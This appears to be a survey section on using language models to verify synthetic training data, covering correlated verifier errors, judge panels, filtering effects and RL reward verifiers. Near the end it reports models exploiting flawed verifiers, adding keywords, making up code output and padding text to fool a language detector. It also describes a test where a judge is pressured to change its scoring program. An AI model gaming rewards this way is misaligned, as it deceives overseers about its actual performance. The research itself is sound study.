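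Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so its solution is consistent but wrong. Errors of this kind could also be why APIGen's semantic checker rejected so few of DeepSeek-V2's function calls.

To illustrate the consequence for data filtering, suppose a weak generator gets half its answers wrong and a strong one gets a fifth wrong. Assume the verifier has Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rates and rejects 10% of correct answers from either generator.

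| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 50% | 20% |
| False-accept rate | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong answers after filtering | 26% | 19% |

Filtering nearly halves the error rate of the weak generator's data but barely changes that of the strong generator's. The strong generator's data still contain fewer errors, so this is no reason to choose a weaker model. But a developer who switches to a better generator may then be paying for a filter that has little effect. A better verifier may not fix this. On solutions by strong generators, filtering with GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by at most about ten percentage points.

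Those models are now old, but *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult mathematics. All three caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but Claude marked almost everything as correct, whichever model had written it.

The study of medical images separates these effects better because it adjusts for how convincing each model's errors are in general. Without that adjustment, a strong model may miss its own errors only because they are the hardest in the test to detect.

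### Blind re-judging

In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a second judgment to check the scoring of computer tasks. GLM-5.2 writes the tasks and also acts as the judge. After a first round of scoring, the judge starts a fresh session, inspects the computer's files and databases from before and after an agent's run, and reaches a verdict without being told the earlier one. If the verdicts differ, the scoring program or the rubric may be faulty, and the pipeline sends it for repair.

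The researchers then pressure the judge by telling it that an independent audit reached the opposite conclusion and letting it edit the scoring program. To pass, the judge must defend its verdict with evidence. If it changes the program to fit the false claim, the task fails the check.

Blind re-judging has an advantage over solving a problem again, because the judge can look for evidence that the generator didn't use. The judge is also told not to treat the agent's own statements as proof. If an agent writes a note saying that it put the right product in a shopping basket, the judge has to check the shop's database. But GLM-5.2 has the same abilities in a fresh session, so it may misread the same file in the same way twice.

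Wang and colleagues tested the blind judgment and the false audit together by removing both. The average score of a small model trained on the data fell from 31.9% to 27.9% on four benchmarks, but its score on one of them rose from 17.2% to 24.1%, so the benefit is uncertain.

### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, is meant to replace a general judgment with one observation that would show whether the answer is wrong. It reviews only answers that the model has already accepted, such as "liver" when the question is which organ looks abnormal in an abdominal scan.

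1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. This time it says "spleen".
2. The model receives both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "On which side of the image is the abnormal area?"
3. In a fresh conversation, the model receives the image and this question, but neither answer. It records what it sees.
4. The model receives that observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If it picks "spleen", MirageCheck revokes the acceptance of "liver".

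The second answer serves only to find something worth checking and doesn't count as a vote. Both answers are hidden during the observation, and revealing them at that step raised the false-accept rate by 3 points.

Averaged over all models and datasets, MirageCheck reduced the false-accept rate from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best existing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer, reached 59.4%. (Another table in the paper gives 39.5% for MirageCheck and 58.9% for the existing method, so the improvement is either 14.6 or 19.4 points.)

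Revoking acceptances produces this gain but also discards some correct answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with two simpler ways of revoking acceptances. The last column assumes that half the answers are wrong before filtering.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-checking | 72.5% | 14.8% | 46% |
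| Revoke as many as MirageCheck does, at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 46% |
| Answer again and revoke if the answers differ | 64.9% | 18.7% | 44% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 37% |

MirageCheck revoked about 44% of the wrong acceptances, but also about 19% of the correct ones. This is clearly better than rejecting answers at random, but more than a third of the kept answers would still be wrong.

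It is also unclear how MirageCheck catches so many errors. It turns differences between an answer and a blind second answer into questions, so there should be no question when the two agree. On this dataset, the second answer contradicted only about a tenth of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, yet MirageCheck revoked acceptance of four times as many.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. In a comparison on two datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76%.

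Another experiment supports the idea behind the method, but also shows how weak these verifiers are. The models judged proposed answers to questions about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Unaided, they returned a correct verdict 48% of the time. This rose to 57% when they were given the coordinate that settled the question, while an accurate but irrelevant coordinate didn't help. Even with the deciding coordinate, they were wrong or gave no usable verdict 43% of the time, so a shared blind spot can't be their only problem.

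False acceptances do further damage when a pipeline uses the verdicts to guide repairs. Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts and explanations as feedback. With ordinary self-checking, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3%, so the better verifier prevented the drop but barely improved on the first attempt.

A similar check could work for text records that contain the necessary evidence. For the restaurant booking with the wrong party size, a pipeline could ask a model how many people the request mentions, without showing it the function call, and then have a program compare the answer with the party size in the call. This would not help with a question such as the year of a treaty unless the pipeline also gave the model a source containing the answer.

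## Does adding a different verifier, or several, catch more errors?

If checks make their errors independently and each passes 10% of bad records, only 1% should get past two checks and 0.1% past three. If their errors are not independent, the rates can't be multiplied this way.

Suppose 10% of bad records contain an error that every check misses, and each check independently has a 0.1 probability of passing any other bad record. A single check then passes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 of the bad records. A developer who measured that 19% and assumed the checks were fully independent would expect 0.19³, or about 0.7%, to pass three checks, but the actual share is 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1, or about 10%. The first check removes most of the ordinary errors, so most of the records that reach the later checks contain errors they can't catch.

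Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general model. Each bad record has its own probability α of passing a check, and a pipeline keeps a record only if all k checks accept it. The share of bad records that gets through is the average of αᵏ over all the bad records. Under independence it would be the average α raised to the power k, which is smaller unless every bad record has the same α. In Han's main example, half the records are bad, a single check passes 30% of them, and two verdicts on the same bad record have a correlation of 0.3:

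| Checks | Bad share of kept records, if independent | Bad share of kept records, if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

More checks still help in this example, but much more slowly. If some errors pass every check, though, adding checks can only reduce the error rate so far. With half the records bad and a tenth of those undetectable, at least about 9% of the kept records will be bad however many checks the pipeline runs.

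Han assumes that every check has the same chance of passing a given record, which fits repeated calls to one model better than a panel of different models. The basic version also assumes that no check ever rejects a good record. When Han drops that assumption, adding checks can make the kept data worse. In one example, each check accepts 67% of good records and 30% of bad ones on average. Five checks raise the share of good records in the kept data from 50% to 79%, but with twenty checks the share falls to 62%, because few good records have a high enough chance of passing each check to get through all twenty.

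Han tested the model only on simulated data, so the results don't show how strongly real verifiers' errors are correlated. Under the model, a developer could estimate this by collecting the generator's own errors and running the verifier on each one at least twice. Finding the floor takes far more calls. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per record were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

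### Asking the same model again

Peng and colleagues tested repeated checks on a fifth of their benchmark. They had six models each vote several times on whether an agent's work met a requirement, and took each model's majority verdict. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On the coding logs, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, but nine votes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.6.

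Majority voting over repeated calls strengthens whichever verdict a model already tends to give. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong about roughly 20% of the coding requirements. On those, a single call gave the right verdict 10.5% of the time, while a majority vote of five calls was right only 4.4% of the time. Repeating the call removes random errors, but a model that misreads a requirement will mostly misread it again.

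### How similar are different models' errors?

A different model might not share the misreading. Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped least when models checked their own solutions, more when the verifier was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. The gain was smaller when the verifier's own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Models that were good at solving problems were somewhat better at verifying solutions from other families.

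Different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For pairs of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they had both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
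|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a developer who picked those two for diversity would have gained almost nothing. The researchers knew of no public link between them.

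These figures matter most for a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers. Suppose it also gets half of the generator's failed questions wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the generator's errors, compared with 17% if it chose at random among three wrong options. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also cluster on them.

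Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose CAPA, which corrects for this. Like Cohen's kappa, it divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

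If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and always fully confident, they would both be right on 81% by chance and share a wrong answer on another 0.3%. Their expected agreement is therefore about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. For two models that are each right only half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.85, because much less of that agreement would be expected by chance.

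Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Models accepted their own errors on medical image questions, and this bias is wider because it extends to any model that makes similar mistakes.

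In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, even when they come from different developers. This weakens the case for using two strong models as verifiers instead of one. But both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, and mainly multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how far the trend has continued.

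### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of LLM judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

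If k judges have an average correlation c between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

effective votes. This is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. With c = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with c = 1 they are worth one. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

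Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94% accuracy on these sentences. The real panel reached 72%, about the same as its best member, and on three other tasks it did worse:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task on other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
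| More likely of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge. A developer without a labeled sample might easily pick a worse one. A developer who has a labeled sample may do better to test a few candidates and keep the best than to run all nine. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using more complicated statistics, hardly helped.

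Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. If all nine models prefer such a reading, the calculation counts it as a shared mistake. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity can't explain most of the effect.

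Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family to 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than all nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

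As an example of how such a correlation affects a dataset, suppose 300 of 1,000 records are bad, and two verifiers each accept 20% of the bad records and reject 10% of the good ones. The pipeline keeps a record only if both verifiers accept it.

| | Good records kept | Bad records kept | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 630 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 592 | 31 | 4.9% |
| Two, independent | 567 | 12 | 2.1% |

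The second verifier still removes about half of the bad records that the first one let through, though an independent verifier would have removed four-fifths. The correlated pair also rejects fewer good records than an independent pair would, because the two verifiers share some of their false rejects.

### Why average correlation isn't enough

A dataset builder mainly wants to know how often all the verifiers fail together. Effective votes can't show this because they summarize how pairs of verifiers behave. Suppose three verifiers each miss 50 of 100 bad records, and each pair misses 25 in common. All three might miss the same 25, with each missing another 25 alone, so 25 bad records pass all three. Or each pair might miss a different 25, which the third verifier catches, so no bad record passes all three. The correlation between each pair is zero in both cases.

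*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) directly measured how often models all fail on the same problem. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models tested were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, so no way of combining their answers could get those problems right. That share was about two and a half times what a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted. On 130 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right on every question, so the difficulty there is knowing which model to believe.

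### A panel that did help

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of seven models to check a synthetic dataset of 12,726 records at Amazon. Each record pairs a product description with a claimed attribute and a label for whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the description of a laptop stand with "Silver Finish" in its title supports the color silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight open. Each model judged every record with three different prompts, giving 21 votes per record, at a total cost of $290.50.

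The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so by the same formula the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority verdict was still more accurate than any single judge. With three votes, using three model families gave 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

These comparisons are biased toward the panel. Experts decided the correct label only where the majority had contradicted the dataset's original label. In the other 89% of cases, the researchers took the majority's verdict as correct, so a single judge that disagreed with it was marked wrong even if it was right. An expert later checked 400 of those cases and overturned 12, so the bias is probably small, but the differences between judges are small too.

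The unanimous verdicts were much more reliable than Kohli's. The expert checked 100 cases in which all 21 judges agreed and overturned none, which rules out an error rate much above 3%. The task partly explains the difference, because whether a title mentions a color is less open to interpretation than whether one sentence implies another. In the audited cases, the judges' verdict also matched the chosen label that the generator had written the description to fit. That match is a different kind of evidence from another opinion on the finished text.

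### Verifiers with different mistakes

Results from Peng and colleagues' rubric benchmark are more hopeful. Three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs, which the paper calls surprisingly low.

Whether it is low depends on what chance would produce, because two accurate verifiers rarely make errors at the same time even if they are unrelated. If each is wrong on a share e of the cases, independently, both are wrong on e² and at least one is wrong on 2e − e². The overlap is one divided by the other:

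e² / (2e − e²) = e / (2 − e).

Peng and colleagues don't define overlap, which usually means shared errors divided by all errors. They also don't give plain error rates, so the table below uses the three models' balanced accuracy, which makes the results approximate.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Overlap expected by chance | 3.8% | 7.0% |
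| Observed overlap | 16.1% | 20.6% |

These verifiers' errors overlap about four times as often as they would by chance on the reports and three times as often on the coding logs, so they are correlated as well. But the correlation is only 0.2 to 0.25, well below Kohli's 0.39. When one verifier is wrong about a requirement, another is also wrong about 28% of the time on the reports and 34% on the coding logs. A second verifier would therefore disagree with roughly two-thirds or more of the first one's mistakes, but the pipeline would still need a way to decide which one is right.

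### A second reviewer from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second opinion from the same model with one from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Reviewers received only the finished text and listed the problems they found.

With two reviews each, the results were:

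| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in separate fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85. Independent reviewers with the same individual totals would have shared about 24 and found about 96 together, so here too the reviewers missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have.

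The improvement of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, but it may have little to do with using two different models. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, finding about 40% of the planted errors in an average review, compared with 27% for Claude. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. Using a different but weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the single reviewer did not help, since it found only 24% of the errors.

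There are other reasons for caution. Song is the only author, and the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song excluded one run because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The comparison above uses the first of three runs, and other combinations of runs gave totals as low as 45% for mixed pairs and 30% for Claude alone. A program counted the matches partly by keyword, using Korean descriptions of the errors. It may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a generator makes by itself.

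Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code with the same instructions, but GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials. If that holds for other models, the most useful second verifier depends on what the records contain, so a developer would have to test candidates on each kind of data.

A second check can also use different evidence from the first. For example, a program that looks up a date in a calendar can't share a model's false belief about that date. Han recommends using tools and outside sources as well as different model families. Running code against tests from several writers follows the same idea. In ToolLoop, programs and an LLM verifier rejected almost entirely different records.

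### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between verifiers helps identify likely errors, even when nobody knows which verifier is right. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was wrong on 37% of the sentence pairs where the judges were split, about four times the error rate where they were unanimous. Scarinci and colleagues used a similar signal, sending experts only the 1,416 records (11%) on which the panel's majority contradicted the original label. They estimate that this raised label accuracy from 90.5% to 97.9%.

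Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheaper way to detect disagreement. The second model doesn't write a verdict at all. It reads the generator's answer once, and a program records the probability p that it gave to each token. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p).

A higher score means that the second model gave the answer a lower probability. For example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the correct year is 1941. If the second model gives the token "1942" a probability of 0.02, the score is 50. If the probability is 0.5, the score is 2.

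The researchers measured how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's uncertainty about its own answer. This uncertainty is a weak signal because a model can be confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the generator's uncertainty sometimes worked better.

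An AUROC of 0.73 is too low for a filter that discards records without further checks. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one would look more suspicious more than a quarter of the time. All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The score is better suited to choosing which records get a more demanding check, and it takes far less compute than having the second model write its own answer. Gorbett and Jana suggest using it to pick out hard or ambiguous training examples. Some high-scoring records will be correct answers to difficult questions, which is another reason not to discard them automatically.

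Disagreement between models can't reveal errors they all share, such as those Kohli's nine judges made unanimously on 29 sentence pairs. An audit therefore still needs a sample of the records on which the models agree.

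## Does filtering with a verifier produce better training data?

Removing wrong records should help a model that trains on the rest. It did in APIGen, where putting rejected function calls back into the training data lowered scores. But a filter may also change the data in other ways, such as discarding hard problems more often than easy ones or leaving only answers that resemble one another. Researchers test whether a filter helps overall by training copies of the same model on differently filtered data and comparing their scores.

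In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) made several of these comparisons for programming. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the problems, the solutions and the unit tests, which are short programs that run a solution on a chosen input and check its output. A solution could enter the training set if it passed at least a fraction τ of the tests for its problem. Pipelines typically set τ to 1, so they reject any solution that fails even one test.

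For each version of the filter, the researchers trained Command 7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 70,000 synthetic records that had passed, 70,000 public programming examples and a small amount of other text. The scores below are the percentage of benchmark problems that the trained model solved at its first attempt, averaged over three runs.

### Better tests, more tests and lower thresholds

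The researchers compared three ways of prompting for tests:

| Tests | What the test writer receives | Score compared with minimal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The problem | – |
| Structured | The problem, a solution and the minimal tests, with a request to cover edge cases | +3 points |
| Contrastive | The problem, several solutions and some initial tests, with a request for tests that at least one solution fails | +4 points |

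With contrastive tests, the trained model scored 7 points higher than the base model, so better tests accounted for more than half of the total gain.

Adding more tests of the same kind was less useful. Requiring two passes instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but with three or four tests it fell again. It may have fallen because the stricter filters removed more of the problems that another LLM rated as hard.

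Generated tests are sometimes wrong, and a correct solution is kept only if it passes all of them. Suppose 10% of the tests for easy problems and 30% of those for hard problems are wrong. A correct solution to an easy problem then passes one test 90% of the time and four tests 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For a hard problem, the figures are 70% and 24%. If half the correct solutions are for hard problems, hard problems account for 44% of the correct solutions that pass one test, but only 27% of those that pass four.

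Losing hard problems makes the trained model worse. In a separate experiment, Gureja and colleagues kept the share of medium problems at 40%. A model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy, although solutions in both sets only had to pass 60% of their tests. This gain was larger than any they got by changing the tests.

For most programming languages, requiring solutions to pass only 60% to 80% of tests (τ between 0.6 and 0.8) also gave better results than requiring them to pass every test (τ = 1), but this was safe only with strong tests. On LBPP, a benchmark of fairly difficult problems, lowering τ to 0.7 raised the score by about 1 point with structured tests and reduced it by 0.5 with minimal ones. These differences are small, but they make sense, because a solution that passes 70% of its tests is probably close to correct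 if the tests are thorough but may not be if they are trivial.

The researchers also tried replacing the tests with an LLM that read several solutions to each problem and picked one it considered correct. Training on the solutions picked by GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about as well as training on solutions that had passed structured tests. Each LLM's selection overlapped with the tests' selection by only about 33%, and the two LLMs' selections overlapped by 49%. Quite different selections can therefore be equally good for training, though some of the difference is probably chance, because a problem can have several correct solutions and the LLM picks just one.

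### What experts thought of the tests

Gureja and colleagues had programmers review 300 Python solutions, 200 that the minimal tests had accepted and 100 that they had rejected. Junior experts judged the generated tests and wrote more of their own, which two senior experts corrected and extended. Only 21% of the generated test suites were correct and complete, while another 53.6% were correct but left out cases.

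The generated tests and the experts' tests often disagreed about which solutions worked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance. Kappa between the junior and senior experts' tests was 0.77, but the senior experts had started from the junior experts' work, so some of that agreement was to be expected.

The junior experts' tests passed 49% of the solutions that the generated tests rejected. If the kappa of 0.07 refers to roughly the same expert tests, it implies that about 57% of the accepted solutions passed them, so a solution that passed the generated tests was only slightly more likely to be correct than one that failed. The experts' tests may have been harsh, since they also covered error handling that a problem might not have asked for. The review included only minimal tests, the weakest of the three kinds.

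Another experiment shows that correctness matters for training, although these results might suggest otherwise. The researchers built two training sets of 41,000 solutions to the same problems. The solutions passed 85% of their tests on average in one set and 5% in the other. The model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher.

The gap between 85% and 5% may explain how such unreliable tests could still be useful. A program that fails nearly every test probably doesn't work at all, while many of the rejected solutions in the expert review may have failed only one test. The experiment could also use only problems for which the generator had written both a good and a bad solution, which is less common for hard problems.

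### Filters that made no difference

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found no benefit from filtering answers. They were building a public dataset to teach models to reason, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writing the answers. For each filter they generated 63,200 answers, kept 31,600 that passed and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The results for mathematics data were:

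| Answers used for training | Average score on eight benchmarks | Score on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| 31,600 chosen at random | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| 31,600 chosen for shortness | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| 31,600 verified by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |

The LLM verifier may have done harm, since its average score is 1.6 points below random selection's, with standard errors of about 0.5. With code and science data, some filters did better than random selection, but none clearly beat using all the answers. Gureja and colleagues report that the filters that failed to help included unit tests written by an LLM.

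Filtering the questions did help. Guha and colleagues gained about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code over random selection by keeping the questions that an LLM rated as difficult or answered at greatest length. Hard problems also helped in the programming experiments, but such filtering doesn't always help. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, filtering by difficulty or by length lowered performance. The researchers blamed a loss of variety in the answers and kept all 583,000 examples.

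Guha and colleagues don't explain why removing wrong answers didn't help. DeepSeek-R1 may have made too few mistakes for a filter to matter, or a model may learn something from a long chain of reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. The verifier may also have rejected good answers to the hardest questions.

Filtering may help less when the generator is strong. *CuratorKIT* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered training data from generators of three sizes, scoring the trained model by how closely its answers matched reference answers (ROUGE-L). Filtering improved the score by 3.1% with a generator of 1.7 billion parameters, but only 0.5% with generators of 4 and 8 billion. Unfiltered data from the largest generator gave a better score than filtered data from the smallest, 0.573 against 0.539. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Provenance-Grounded Gating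 and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* that the generator's size mattered more than filtering or repairing its output.

Higher-quality data may also be no more useful for the task. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) compares four versions of a question-and-answer corpus made from recorded speech. Four LLM judges and six human experts ranked the versions in the same order, but the higher-ranked versions didn't make retrieval more accurate.

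### Checking questions for reinforcement learning

Verifiers may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a question several times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Training rewards mistakes if the stored answer is wrong, and the model learns nothing from an impossible question because every attempt fails.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SynthRL* with mathematics questions about images. They took questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in at least 12 of 16 attempts and had a Gemini model rewrite each to be harder while keeping the same answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then attempted each new question 16 times. The researchers kept the question if the model reached the original answer at least four times, but at least two times fewer than it had with the original version.

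Starting from 4,000 original questions, they trained the same model with several versions of the added data:

| Added questions | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Harder questions, no verifier | 55.8 |
| Verified by a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7 |
| Verified by a single attempt from the model in training | 56.5 |
| Verified by 16 attempts from the model in training | 57.2 |

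Without a verifier, the new questions slightly reduced performance overall. Using a different model as the verifier was no better than having the model check its own questions. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that models are worst at checking their own work, but the verifier also measures difficulty. A question that Gemini solves in 6 of 16 attempts could be far too hard for a much smaller model, so the result doesn't show which model is better at spotting errors. The differences are also small, and for every version the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks.

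The correctness check is weaker than the researchers' phrase "near-perfect correctness" suggests. For example, a rewrite might change a question's right answer from 12 to 15. If the model overlooks the change and still answers 12 in a third of its attempts, the question passes and training rewards the wrong answer.

*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) checks feasibility more directly. It trains an agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question from a few documents and answers it twice, once from those documents and once from the top 40 results of a simple keyword search. The pipeline keeps the question if the two answers share enough words. A match suggests that the agent's search tool can find the necessary evidence, though Gemini could also make the same mistake both times.

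Training on questions that had skipped this check gave worse results, which supports using a verifier. Adding verified synthetic questions to the original ones raised the agent's exact-match accuracy from 31.7% to 34.5% on the benchmark it had trained for, and by 4 to 10 points on three others. But the agent made no progress when Goel and colleagues trained it on the verified synthetic questions alone.

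### When the verifier sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, an LLM or a program can also judge each answer during training. The most common methods then compare the attempts at a question with each other. An attempt with reward r gets a weight of

(r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and training makes attempts with positive weights more likely. If the verifier accepts one of four attempts, that attempt has a weight of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If it accepts all four, the rewards don't differ and there is nothing to learn.

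Random verifier errors do little damage unless they are very frequent. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors in the rewards for programming and reports a best score of 0.892 when the false-accept and false-reject rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. The score fell to 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts are no better than chance. Most of these figures come from a single run. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that the outcome depends on Youden's index, J = 1 − false-reject rate − false-accept rate. The model can learn if J is above zero, and training collapses if J is below zero.

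Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to a perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic and trained two small models with it:

| Verifier's error | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Learns more slowly, but ends at a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | Learns more slowly, but ends at a similar level |
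| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

False rejects did less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

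The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behavior. With "Certainly", a model usually added the word and solved the problem as before. With "python", it wrote code that never ran and made up the output.

An audit of the verifier before training may not predict how well the final model performs. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final model was worse because it had learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step largely prevented the early plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

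Blind spots that the verifier shares with the model can be especially harmful. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Because the model already tended to make those mistakes, it earned 149% more reward in training than with correct answers, but its real accuracy fell.

### Model collapse

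Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, particularly over several rounds. Errors build up, and rare material disappears. If one record in a thousand is of a rare kind, a random sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on a sample without any may never produce one.

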